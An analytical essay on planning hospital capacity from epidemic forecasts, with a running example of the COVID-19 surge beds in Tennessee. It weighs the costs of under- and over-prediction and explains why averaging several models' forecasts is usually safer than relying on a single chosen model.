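Tennessee's hospitals ran short of capacity the following winter. By November 2020, they were setting records for COVID-19 patients almost daily, and emergency departments in Nashville were sending ambulances elsewhere. KFF Health News' *As Hospitals Fill With COVID Patients, Medical Reinforcements Are Hard to Find* reported that the state would have struggled to staff its overflow sites because hospitals could barely staff the beds they already had. In December, dozens of hospitals stopped accepting transfers, according to the Associated Press (2020).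 NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee sets new record for COVID hospitalizations* (2021) reported that the number of hospitalized COVID-19 patients peaked at 3,314 in early January. That was about a fifth of the need forecast the previous April, but well over twice the revised figure. The revised forecast covered only the first wave, so it was not wrong about January, but a planner who treated it as the most the state would ever need would have been dangerously short of capacity.

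The shortage of staff lowers the value of the spare beds. Suppose the Memphis site could have prevented 50 deaths in a surge and the authority valued each at $10 million. The loss prevented would be $500 million and the cost-loss ratio about 0.1, so building the site would be worthwhile if the chance of such a surge exceeded about 10%. With staff for only a tenth of the beds, the site might have prevented five deaths, worth $50 million. That is less than the site cost, so building it would not have been worthwhile even if a surge had been certain.

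By May 2020 the United States had spent more than $660 million on emergency field hospitals, most of which had treated nobody, according to *U.S. Field Hospitals Stand Down, Most Without Treating Any COVID-19 Patients* (Rose, 2020). Military leaders still called the programme a success, because full field hospitals would have meant that local hospitals could not cope (KPBS, 2020). Whether it was wise to build the field hospitals depends on how likely a shortage was when officials made the decision and on whether the beds would have had staff, rather than on whether the beds were used.

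### How the decision changes the balance

There is a fairly strong case that a shortage of staffed beds does more harm than a surplus. A patient without intensive care may die, while a spare bed mainly costs money. The case weakens when hospitals free up beds by postponing other treatment, because a cancer patient may then be waiting for a bed that sits empty. Freeing the last bed also usually does more harm than freeing the first, since hospitals normally postpone their least urgent operations first.

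Antiviral drugs keep for some time, so an authority that buys too many can often use the surplus in a later season. It loses the whole price only if the drugs expire. But if supplies are limited, a surplus in one region leaves another short, so over-prediction can also lead to deaths.

Closing schools or businesses burdens nearly everyone from the first day, including people at little risk from the disease. Acting late can be disastrous if infections are doubling every week, but a forecast that is too high can prolong a closure after its benefits have shrunk. The more harmful error may therefore change from under-prediction in the first week of an outbreak to over-prediction by the third month.

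The balance also depends on who pays. The federal government could reimburse all the expenses of the Memphis site, according to Roberts in *COVID surge hospital, never used, closes for good*. Preparing could therefore cost the state close to nothing, and building could look worthwhile to it at almost any probability of a surge. Federal taxpayers faced the full $51.3 million. Postponing surgery burdened hospitals and patients instead. WPLN, a Nashville radio station, reported that the state did not order hospitals to cut back elective operations again in a later surge, though some did so on their own.

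Over-prediction does less harm when the authority can undo its response. It can end an order to postpone surgery a few days after a forecast falls, but it cannot recover the money spent converting a newspaper office into a hospital. Under-prediction also does less harm when hospitals can add capacity quickly. Chile's hospitals could add most kinds of beds within days, so they had less reason to prepare weeks ahead for an unlikely peak. Reversible steps also reduce the disagreement between Taleb and Ioannidis, because an authority can act early and then stop when the data improve.

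The first premise of the argument for combining forecasts is that over-prediction and under-prediction do different amounts of harm. This is true for most of these decisions, although under-prediction is not always worse. The argument does not require it to be, but an authority has to know which error is worse for its own decision before it can choose a quantile.

### Late warnings in growing epidemics

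Surveillance data create another asymmetry, which concerns timing. Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, studied an authority that decides when to start a measure such as a lockdown and when to lift it. It should act once the probability that action is needed reaches a threshold:

threshold = extra cost of a false alarm / (extra cost of a false alarm + extra cost of a missed action)

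Each extra cost is the difference between a wrong choice and the right one. For the surge ward, the threshold is the familiar C/L.

The authority sees reported cases and not infections. Let ρ be the share of infections that become reported cases, d the reporting delay and r the speed of growth or decline. In a simple model with exponential growth, reported cases reach a given alert level later than infections do, by

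ln(1/ρ) / r + d

When an epidemic is growing, under-reporting and delay both make the alert late. When it is waning, under-reporting makes reported cases fall below the alert level too early and delay makes them fall below it too late, so the two errors partly cancel. Suppose infections double every week, and surveillance catches half of them and reports them a week late. The alert comes two weeks late, when infections are four times the alert level. If infections later halve every week, the signal to relax comes on time.

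Parag and colleagues tested this with 1,000 simulated COVID-19 epidemics, in which surveillance caught 38% of infections on average, after a mean delay of 10.8 days. At every alert level they tried, the average lag was more than six times as long during growth as during decline. Estimating how many people each case infects did not solve the problem, because noise destroyed more of the relevant information during growth. They then used an algorithm that projected the costs of acting and waiting each week and chose the best time to act. Noisy data delayed the start of a lockdown by two to four weeks but its end by less than one. For Ebola, which spreads more slowly, the start was delayed by four to five weeks and the end by one to two.

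These results show that an authority relying on reported cases will tend to act late while infections are multiplying. They do not show that a missed action is more harmful than a false alarm, since the harm from each was an input to the simulations. Parag and colleagues suggest acting on weaker evidence during growth, even if this causes more false alarms. That makes sense for a fixed alert level based on case counts. But if the authority's probability already allows for delays and missed infections, also lowering the threshold would correct for the same problem twice.

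The simulations assumed that people mix evenly and that the authority has one measure, which is either on or off. Bed planners may face less noise, because hospital admissions can be more reliable than case counts, though admissions come later in the course of infection. Component models fitted to the same late data can all miss the start of a wave, and combining them does not remove the delay in the data.

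### How sure an authority must be

Taleb and Ioannidis also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Taleb and colleagues want an authority to have "evidence of no harm" before it relaxes about a contagious threat, while Ioannidis and colleagues want it to have good data before it prolongs a costly measure. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

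Richard Rudner set out the central argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner held that we should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The cost-loss ratio quantifies this idea.

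Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and leave the decision to people who know the consequences. Forecast hubs do much the same when they publish quantiles and let each user pick one.

Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) why this division is incomplete. Scientists make uncertain choices before they have a probability to report, such as when they classify ambiguous evidence or choose a model. In her main example, pathologists disagreed about which rat livers in a dioxin study contained tumours, and a stricter or looser reading changed how dangerous the chemical appeared. Epidemic modellers face the same kind of choice when they must assume either an 11-day or a 15-day stay in intensive care, or guess how many people will obey a stay-at-home order. Each option makes either under-prediction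 or over-prediction more likely and reduces the chance of the other.

Modellers are not justified in choosing an assumption just because it produces a more cautious forecast. The harm an error would cause can be a reason to ask for more evidence, but it is not evidence about how long patients stay in hospital. When the data are consistent with two assumptions, modellers can publish results under both and let the authority choose between them, considering the consequences it would face from each error.

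### Planning with a range of costs

An authority often knows its costs only roughly, but Parag and colleagues point out that it can try several thresholds and see whether the decision changes. Suppose its advisers place C/L for a surge ward anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4. They should all agree to open the ward if the probability of needing it is 60%, and not to open it if the probability is 5%. Their disagreement about costs matters only when the probability is between 10% and 40%. In that range, the authority might pay for something smaller and reversible, such as training extra staff, while it waits for the next forecast.

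It can look for a number of beds whose expected cost is never far above the lowest achievable. The table below uses the earlier forecast, with a mean of 200 beds and a standard deviation of 40, and assumes that a missing bed costs between 4 and 19 times as much as an idle one. It gives the expected cost above the lowest achievable, in units of the cost of one idle bed.

| Beds provided | Extra cost if the ratio is 4 | Extra cost if the ratio is 19 |
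|---|---|---|
| 234 | 0 | 40 |
| 253 | 6 | 5 |
| 266 | 14 | 0 |

With 253 beds, the authority pays at most about 6 more than it would if it knew the ratio exactly. This compromise is nearer the high end of the range because providing too few beds when shortages are very costly is the more expensive mistake. Planning is harder when it is unclear whether a shortage or a surplus costs more. If the ratio could be anything from one half to 9, the best provision could be anything from 183 to 251 beds. The best compromise is then about 228 beds, which could cost 15 more than necessary.

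## Why an average is safer than a single chosen model

An authority that has settled on the costs of shortages and surpluses still has to decide which forecast to rely on. Suppose the quantile rule, applied to three different models, gives 180, 220 and 290 beds for the same week. The authority could choose one of these numbers or use their average, 230. A simple mathematical result supports using the average, whether or not shortages cost more than surpluses.

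### What averaging guarantees

A loss function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Squared error, pinball loss and linex loss are all convex. Under any convex loss, the loss of the average forecast is never greater than the average loss of the individual models.

To prove this, write e₁, …, eₙ for the models' errors and ē for their average. All the models face the same outcome, so ē is also the error of the average forecast. Because the loss is convex, some straight line touches its graph at ē and lies on or below the graph everywhere else. If that line has slope g, then for every model

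loss(eᵢ) ≥ loss(ē) + g × (eᵢ − ē)

Now average both sides over the models. The differences eᵢ − ē average to zero, so the last term disappears:

average of loss(eᵢ) ≥ loss(ē)

The models don't have to be accurate, unbiased or independent for this to hold. It is true for every possible outcome, so it is also true over a whole season.

The table applies it to the three forecasts, with a cost of 9 for each missing bed and 1 for each idle bed.

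| Beds needed | Loss at 180 | Loss at 220 | Loss at 290 | Average of the three losses | Loss at 230 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 630 | 270 | 40 | 313 | 180 |
| 150 | 30 | 70 | 140 | 80 | 80 |

If patients need 250 beds, two forecasts are too low and one is too high, so their errors partly cancel in the average. If patients need 150 beds, all three forecasts are too high, so no errors cancel. None cancel at 350 beds either, because all three forecasts are too low, and the average forecast's loss and the average of the three individual losses are both 1,080. Under pinball loss, averaging helps only when the forecasts fall on both sides of the outcome. Under squared error, it helps whenever the forecasts differ, and the gain equals their variance.

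The guarantee is relative to a model picked at random, so the average forecast may not beat the best model. When patients need 250 beds, the highest forecast gives a loss of only 40, and an authority that knew which model to trust would do far better than one that averaged. But the average cannot do worse than the worst model, which gives some protection to an authority that might have picked that model.

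The guarantee also does not mean that the average will beat most of the models. Suppose four models forecast 240, 250, 260 and 1,000 beds, and patients need 250. The average forecast is 437.5 and loses 187.5, which is less than the models' average loss of 212.5. But three of the four models lose 90 or less. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) found something similar when they applied 14 models to real COVID-19 hospital data from five countries in 2020. By average rank on the weighted interval score (WIS), the plain average came behind 12 of the 14 models, while the median combination came first. The guarantee does not cover the median, which can lose more than the models do on average, but the median is much less sensitive to one extreme forecast.

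The result also holds for probability forecasts. Averaging the models' values at every quantile level never gives a worse WIS than the models' average WIS, because the WIS is a weighted sum of pinball losses.

Some real losses are not convex, and averaging can then do worse than picking a forecast at random. Suppose any shortage of beds forces a hospital to close its emergency department, a loss of 100 however many beds are missing, and idle beds cause no loss. If patients need 250 beds, planning for the forecasts of 180, 220 and 290 leads to losses of 100, 100 and 0, an average of 67, but planning for the average forecast of 230 leads to a loss of 100. Averaging can also do worse when losses level off, for instance because a neighbouring hospital can take any number of patients once transfers have begun.

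### How combined forecasts have done in practice

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared the US COVID-19 hub's combined forecast of deaths with 26 submitted models and with a baseline that carried forward the latest week's deaths. The evaluation covered 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The combined forecast's mean absolute error was 0.66 times the baseline's, compared with 0.67 times for the best model and 0.87 times for the median model.

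The average of the 26 models' scores was about 1.02, so an authority that picked one at random would have done no better, on average, than one that assumed next week's deaths would equal this week's. Excluding two very inaccurate models lowers the average to about 0.9. Combining the models' forecasts cut the error by about 35% compared with a random pick from all 26, but by only about 1% compared with the best model.

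For influenza, several models beat the combination. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, found that the combination ranked second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23. The table gives the weighted interval score (WIS) relative to the baseline, and the ranks exclude the baseline.

| Forecasts | Combined forecast | Best component model | Worst component model | Rank of combined forecast |
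|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, 2020–21 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 3.17 | 1st of 27 |
| Influenza admissions, 2021–22 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 1.97 | 2nd of 22 |
| Influenza admissions, 2022–23 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.88 | 5th of 17 |

In every row, the combined forecast's score is much closer to the best model's than to the worst's. Its accuracy also varied less from state to state. In 2022–23, the relative WIS of the influenza models in individual states ranged from 0.32 to 12.35, while the combined forecast's ranged from 0.63 to 1. A state health department that relied on the wrong model could have had a score twelve times as bad as the baseline's, whereas the combined forecast did at least as well as the baseline in every state.

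The COVID-19 results follow the same pattern. Cramer and colleagues ranked all the models on each forecast of deaths. The combined forecast ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time, which no other model managed, but it ranked first less often than any other model. That is to be expected of an average, since some model is usually closer to the outcome.

The result was much the same in 2025–26, the newest full season. The US combined influenza forecast ranked 7th of 39 models, so an authority picking one of the others at random would have been far more likely to choose one of the 32 that did worse than one of the six that did better.

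In England's forecasts for winter 2024–25, the gain from combining models varied greatly between diseases. Kennedy and colleagues report that the combined influenza forecast scored 58% better than the individual models on average. For COVID-19, combining made almost no difference. According to the paper's summary, the combined forecast scored 2% better, but the averages in its results section show it scoring slightly worse, at 4.69 against 4.61 (lower is better). The guarantee for quantile averages does not apply because the agency pooled simulated futures from its models. COVID-19 admissions were also nearly flat that winter, and most models do well when little changes.

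Combined forecasts have done worst when epidemics changed fast. Influenza rose unusually early and steeply in the United States in autumn 2022. Mathis and colleagues found that, in the worst week, the combined forecast's 95% prediction intervals for one week ahead contained only 29% of outcomes. For four weeks ahead, the lowest figure was 15%. Cramer and colleagues found that most models, and the combination, forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling.

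This last finding bears on the second premise of the argument for combining, that nobody can tell beforehand which model will err in the costly direction. A planner can often guess the direction of the error. During a steep rise, for example, forecasts will probably be too low. But this doesn't help the planner choose between models if nearly all of them are too low, and an error that most models share also limits what averaging can achieve.

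### How correlated errors limit the gain

J. M. Bates and Clive Granger made forecast combination a field of research in 1969. As Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Forecast combinations*, they looked for the weights that would give a combination of two unbiased forecasts the smallest error variance. If the forecasts' errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation r, the best weight on the first forecast is

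(s₂² − r × s₁ × s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

and the second forecast gets the rest. Suppose the standard deviations are 30 and 40 beds. If the correlation is 0.3, the better model should get a weight of about 0.70, and the combination has a standard deviation of 27.1. Equal weights give 28.4. Either way, adding the worse model improves on the better one.

If the correlation is 0.8, equal weights give 33.2, which is worse than the 30 from the better model alone. The best possible weights give 29.9, which is barely better than 30, and they require a negative weight on the worse model. Adding a model therefore helps most when it is about as good as the others and makes different mistakes.

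The formula is simpler for n unbiased models of equal quality. Suppose each has error variance s² and every pair of errors has correlation r. The sum of the errors then has n variances of s² and n × (n − 1) covariances of r × s². Dividing the total by n² gives the error variance of the equally weighted average:

s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding models shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below r × s². The table gives the standard deviation of the average's error when each model's error has a standard deviation of 40 beds.

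| Number of models | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 33.5 | 38.5 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 32.0 | 38.2 |
| 28 | 7.6 | 31.4 | 38.0 |
| No limit | 0 | 31.0 | 37.9 |

With a correlation of 0.6, the first four models provide most of the benefit, and 28 models reduce the error about as much as 1.6 independent ones would. The formula also assumes that the models are right on average, since averaging cannot remove a shared bias.

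Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among a subset of the models that forecast COVID-19 cases for the US hub between July 2020 and December 2022. The average correlation between two models was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three groups by similarity, the average within a group was 0.82, and some pairs exceeded 0.95. They conclude that the hub was in effect combining a few families of models, because most teams used similar methods and the same surveillance data.

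Their estimate of what the hub lost through this is too high. They assume 28 unbiased models with independent errors, each with an absolute error 0.95 times the baseline's, and divide by 28 to get an error of 0.03 for the average. Averaging independent errors divides the variance by 28, but the absolute error is proportional to the standard deviation, so it should be divided by the square root of 28, which gives about 0.18. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the result would be about 0.74.

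If each model instead starts at 0.87, the median in the deaths data, the formula gives about 0.68, close to the hub's 0.66. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the correlation comes from forecasts of cases rather than deaths and the models were not equally good.

It is also unrealistic to expect models' errors to be independent. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, divide a forecaster's error into a part that nobody could have predicted and a part that comes from the forecaster's imperfect method. If a new variant arrives without warning, every model will miss its effect, however different their methods are. Some of a 0.6 correlation between models' errors therefore comes from the epidemic itself and would remain whichever models were chosen, so the figure does not mean that the models are 60% redundant.

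The rest depends on which models a hub includes, and the least accurate one can improve the average the most. In the bed example, suppose patients need 230 beds. The forecast of 290 is the worst of the three, but their average is correct. Without that forecast, the average would be 200, or 30 beds short.

*Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024) describes a case in which a model that scored poorly improved the combined forecast. The forecasts were of COVID-19 deaths in Massachusetts, made in late November 2021. Four weeks ahead, two of the better models had weighted interval scores (lower is better) of 20.4 and 38.5, while CovidAnalytics-DELPHI scored 123.4. But it was the only model that forecast too many deaths, and all the others forecast too few, so including it brought the combination closer to the outcome.

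A hub could take this into account when it selects models. *Optimizing the number of models included in outbreak forecasting ensembles* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of choosing four models from past results, using five sets of US influenza and COVID-19 forecasts. A combination of the four models with the best individual records did worse than the hubs' published combinations in four of the five sets. A combination of the four that had worked best together did 5% to 16% better than the published ones in four sets, but 6% worse for COVID-19 deaths.

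Fox and colleagues also tested how many models a combination needs. A random selection of at least four models beat the baseline in all five sets. For influenza admissions, going from four models to seven improved the average score by only 2%, but it narrowed the spread in scores between random selections by 56.5%. The variance formula predicts a similarly small improvement, about 3%, if the correlation is 0.6. A small hub may therefore be nearly as accurate as a large one on average, but its performance depends more on which teams take part.

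Disagreement between the models is also a sign that the combined forecast may be less accurate. In 324 simulated outbreaks, Béchade and colleagues found that the median combination tended to have larger errors when its models were further apart (a correlation of 0.51). When the models agreed closely, the error was usually small. An authority with only one model would not have this warning. Agreement may be less reassuring in a real outbreak, where all the models may depend on the same late or incomplete reports.

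### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Bates and Granger's formula suggests that a hub should do better by giving more weight to its better models. In practice, simple averages often do as well or better, which forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. Wang and colleagues describe several decades of evidence for it, starting with a competition on 1,001 time series in which the simple average outperformed the individual methods.

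The usual explanation is that nobody knows the best weights. A hub has to estimate them from past errors, and those estimates are uncertain. Elliott and Liao calculate that, under ideal conditions, estimating weights for m models from T past forecasts raises the mean squared error above the lowest achievable by a proportion of (m − 1)/T. With 10 models and 30 weeks of data, the increase is 30%. Estimating weights is therefore worthwhile only if a simple average's error would be more than 30% above the lowest achievable.

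In the two-model example with a correlation of 0.3, equal weights have an error variance about 9% above the minimum. Estimating one weight from T past weeks adds a fraction 1/T to that minimum, so the hub would need at least 11 past weeks before it could expect to gain anything from estimating the weight. It would need more if the models' relative skill changed over time.

The possible reduction in error from unequal weights is often small as well. If all the models have the same error variance and every pair has the same correlation, equal weights are best. Elliott and Liao found that professional forecasters of US economic growth had similar error variances and positively correlated errors. They compared equal and estimated weights for 6,648 groups of three forecasters. Equal weights did better in about half the groups on data not used to estimate the weights.

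Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, tested ways of weighting models on three seasons of US hospital admission forecasts. They weighted each model by its WIS over the previous two, four or six weeks, then combined the models with a weighted mean or a weighted median. The table gives the WIS of three of these methods for national admissions, relative to the unweighted median that the hub used. Values below 1 are better than that median.

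| Method | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Weighted median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Weighted median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |

At least one weighted method beat the unweighted median in each season, but no single method did so every season. The best method in 2024–25 had been worse than the baseline two years earlier. The six-week median performed best in 2023–24, but a hub that adopted it after two good seasons would have had worse national forecasts in the third. Choosing a weighting method is therefore difficult for the same reason as choosing a model.

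Weighting worked better for state forecasts. Weights based on the previous two weeks improved on the unweighted median in all three seasons, by 2% to 13%. This fits the estimation-error explanation, because dozens of states provide far more past errors for estimating weights than one national series does. Frutos and colleagues still suggest that the unweighted median may be the better choice until one weighted method proves consistent.

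More flexible weights have had similar results. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the weights of ten models as their relative performance changed over three US waves. Some of its methods had the lowest average WIS, but simple averaging remained competitive. The study used final case counts, so a health authority working with figures still subject to revision might have gained less from adjusting the weights.

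### Whether an authority could pick the best model

In both of the early influenza seasons and in 2025–26, at least one model beat the combined forecast. An authority would have done better using such a model, but only if it could have identified the model before the season.

In *To combine or not to combine*, Hibon and Evgeniou (2005) compared individual and combined forecasts on 3,003 time series from a forecasting competition. They found that the best individual method in hindsight was as accurate on average as the best combination, which undercuts the common claim that combining is inherently more accurate. But forecasters can't identify that method until they know the outcomes. When the researchers applied a simple selection rule that used only data available beforehand, the selected combinations were significantly more accurate than the selected individual methods, and their accuracy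 varied less. The researchers conclude that the advantage of combining is lower risk.

Ray and Reich (2017) found a similar result in an early study of influenza, *Prediction of infectious disease epidemics via weighted density ensembles*. They built combinations of three models using 14 past seasons and tested them on the next five. Overall, the combinations were about as accurate as the best of the three models but more consistent from season to season.

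In the hub records, a good season is some evidence of skill, but not very reliable evidence. Carnegie Mellon University's CMU-TimeSeries had the best influenza forecasts in 2021–22 and beat the combination again the following year, so an authority that chose the previous winner would have done well. But nobody would have chosen the 2022–23 winner, MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, based on its earlier record. Its relative WIS was 0.61 that season but 1.02 the year before, slightly worse than the baseline.

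Models also change between seasons, so a model's early rank may not predict how a later version performs. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* describes *Influpaint*, which uses the kind of AI method that generates images. Its first version came 9th of 17 in 2022–23, with poorly calibrated forecasts. After its developers improved the method and the training data, it was among the top individual models in 2024–25.

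Knowing the phase of the epidemic might help an authority choose a model. In Béchade and colleagues' simulated outbreaks, the statistical model VAR did very well when infections were spreading fast, but six other models beat it when transmission was low. A model that simulated transmission using data on people's movements was the best when transmission was minimal, but seven others beat it when transmission was high. The researchers used this information to build a combination that changed its weights with the rate of spread, which had the best average WIS rank of all the models and combinations in the simulations.

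The advantage did not carry over fully to real data. On the COVID-19 figures from 2020, the plain median ranked ahead of the adaptive combination on three of four measures. VAR, the best single model in the simulations by average rank, ranked around the middle. An authority that had used the simulations to choose a single model would have done much worse than one that took the median of all 14 models.

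These results show that the second premise is too strong as stated. Past performance and the phase of the epidemic both give some information about which model will do well, but it is weak, and choosing a single model based on it has often gone wrong. A hub can use the same information to adjust its weights without relying entirely on one model. A planner who knows that a model uses outdated figures, such as the earlier length of stay in Chile, should correct or drop it before averaging.

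The strongest challenge to combining forecasts may come from models that AI systems write. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a system that produced many programs for forecasting US COVID-19 hospital admissions. Fourteen of the forecasting strategies beat the hub's official combined forecast over three weekly rounds covering 52 states and territories. Over the whole 2024–25 season, one model, run retrospectively, had a lower average weighted interval score (WIS) than the combined forecast in most of those states and territories.

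Three rounds are a short test, and when there are many candidates, some will do well partly by chance. The season-long comparison was retrospective, whereas the hub had to publish its forecasts before the outcomes were known. An authority would also have had to know which of the programs to use. Still, beating the combined forecast in most places over a full season is a substantial result, and better than some recent attempts to improve single models by hand. In *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025), an improved statistical model had an average WIS of 19.6 for COVID-19 admissions, compared with 24.8 for a naive forecast and 14.6 for the combination.

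Ten of the fourteen successful strategies were hybrids that the AI system made by recombining existing models. Much of the improvement may therefore come from combining different methods within one program rather than averaging their forecasts afterwards. A hub could add such programs to its pool, but if many teams use similar AI systems to write their models, the models' errors may become more alike.

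## Whether averaging still pays when costs are unequal

The guarantee for averages holds under any convex loss, so unequal costs give an authority no extra reason to rely on it. They might still change how much averaging reduces the loss, or which combination is best.

### How much a smaller error is worth

When the forecast is unbiased and its errors are normal, the expected cost at the best provision is (u + o) × s × φ(z), as in the 200-bed example, where s is the standard deviation of the error and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at the chosen quantile. The table sets the cost of an idle bed at 1 and compares one model with an average of four whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. Averaging cuts s from 40 beds to 33.5.

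| Cost of a missing bed | Best quantile | Expected cost | One model | Average of four | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 × s | 31.9 | 26.7 | 5.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.75 × s | 70.2 | 58.7 | 11.5 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 2.67 × s | 106.6 | 89.2 | 17.4 |

The saving is 16% in every row, but the absolute saving is larger when a missing bed costs more. An authority that would lose more from a shortage can therefore justify spending more on collecting extra models.

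The larger saving comes from higher stakes, though, not from the inequality. If both errors cost 5, the costs still add up to 10, as in the second row, but averaging saves 26 instead of 11.5. With costs of 9 and 1, the authority can protect itself by leaning towards the error that costs 1, so it depends less on an accurate forecast.

The costs also do not affect which forecast is best here, because the one with the smallest s has the lowest expected cost for every u and o. A hospital that fears shortages and a radiology department that fears idle slots should therefore choose the same forecast but take different quantiles from it.

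Averaging saves proportionally more under linex loss, which grows exponentially with a shortage. If the authority adds the best safety margin, its expected loss is b × a² × s²/2. This is proportional to the variance, so averaging the four models cuts it by 30%. With the earlier values of a = 0.05 and b = 1, the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.4. If the authority provides only the mean, averaging cuts the loss by 52%, from 6.4 to 3.1. Averaging therefore helps an authority most when it has no safety margin, but adding the margin to a single model would help it even more, cutting the loss from 6.4 to 2.0.

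### When errors are skewed

Unequal costs do not change the best weights either, as long as the models' errors are jointly normal. Every weighted average of the models then has a normal error, so two averages can differ only in their mean error and their spread. The authority can adjust the mean error by adding a constant, so the best weights are those that minimize the spread, as under squared error. The same holds for the wider family of elliptical distributions, for which all weighted averages have errors of the same symmetric shape.

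*Optimal forecast combinations under general loss functions and forecast error distributions* (Elliott and Timmermann, 2004) shows that asymmetric losses and skewed errors together can overturn the usual ranking, in which equal weights beat both estimated weights and the best single model. The best weights can depend heavily on how asymmetric the losses are and how skewed the errors are.

Two invented models show how this happens. Model A is usually 10 beds too high, but one week in ten it misses a surge and is 90 too low. Model B is usually 10 beds too low, but one week in ten it raises a false alarm and is 90 too high. Both are right on average, and their errors are independent. The table gives the expected cost after the authority has added the best constant to each forecast.

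| | Model A | Model B | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the error | 30 | 30 | 21 |
| Expected cost if both errors cost 5 | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Expected cost if a missing bed costs 9 and an idle bed 1 | 90 | 10 | 45 |

With equal costs, the average is the best of the three. With costs of 9 and 1, the authority should use model B and add 10 beds. It will then have exactly the right number nine weeks in ten and 100 idle beds in the tenth. Giving model A any weight raises the expected cost, because it brings back some of the missed surges. The guarantee still holds, since the averaged forecast has an expected cost of 45 and the two models' costs average 50, but an authority that knows how the models fail can do much better.

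It would need to know this beforehand, and large misses are rare. Model A has a 12% chance of missing no surges in 20 independent weeks, in which case it would look like a harmless model that runs slightly high. Estimating weights from rare, extreme errors is harder than estimating them from ordinary errors, and past data were often too scarce even for ordinary errors. The example supports using one model when there is a good reason, such as knowledge of how it works, to expect its large errors to be in the less harmful direction, but gives little support to choosing a model because of one good season.

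Skewed errors alone do not usually change the best weights. Chan and Pauwels (2023) show that minimizing absolute error gives the same weights as minimizing squared error, provided the weights sum to one. This holds for a wide class of error distributions, including asymmetric ones. Both losses penalize shortages and surpluses equally, so the result does not extend to an authority with costs of 9 and 1. An earlier working paper, *Equivalence of optimal forecast combinations under affine constraints* (2019), reports that minimizing absolute error gives more robust weights when small samples contain outliers.

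There is little evidence from real forecasts. Van Eijk and Ghosh argue that the usual justifications for equal weights do not extend to asymmetric losses. They combined analysts' forecasts of company revenue using a method that allows for skewed errors with heavy tails. This method did better than ordinary regression at predicting whether revenue would beat expectations, and it beat the equally weighted consensus more often. But neither measure penalizes one direction of error more than the other. The result suggests that skewness matters for revenue forecasts, but doesn't show how much an authority with unequal costs would lose by using equal weights.

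### A test on COVID-19 deaths

*Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts* (Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues, 2023) used an asymmetric loss to evaluate forecasts of cumulative US deaths. The forecasts came from the eight teams that submitted to the US hub every week from 20 June 2020 to 20 March 2021. The benchmark was a quadratic curve fitted to the previous five weekly totals and extended one to four weeks ahead.

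They also tested two combined forecasts. The first, which they called the core ensemble, was the equally weighted average of the eight teams' forecasts. The second was the CDC's published combination, which drew on more teams and switched from an average to a median in July 2020.

For each pair of forecasts, they calculated the difference in loss every week and tested whether its average was further from zero than chance would explain. Errors became much more volatile in November, so they split the 40 weeks into two periods of 20 and used a version of the test designed for small samples. They ran the test with each of four losses: the absolute error, the squared error, the absolute error relative to that week's deaths, and a linex loss that penalized under-prediction more.

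The table gives mean absolute errors relative to the benchmark, so values below 1 are better than the benchmark.

| Weeks ahead | CDC combination, June–October | Best team, June–October | CDC combination, November–March | Best team, November–March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.58 | 2.05 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1.14 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

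One week ahead, the simple curve beat every team and both combinations. In the first half, the three- and four-week forecasts from both combinations had smaller errors than any single team's and beat the benchmark by a statistically significant margin. In the second half, their errors at those horizons were still smaller than the benchmark's, but the difference was no longer significant. Coroneo and colleagues caution that this does not show the forecasts had become less valuable, because more volatile errors also make a real difference harder to detect.

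Northeastern University's model significantly outperformed the CDC combination at every horizon in the second half. An authority choosing a model in early November would have had little reason to pick it, because it had ranked fourth of the eight teams in four-week-ahead forecasts. Georgia Tech's and the University of Massachusetts's models had ranked highest and were almost tied. Over the following months, Georgia Tech's four-week error was 23% larger than the combination's, while Massachusetts's was 8% smaller.

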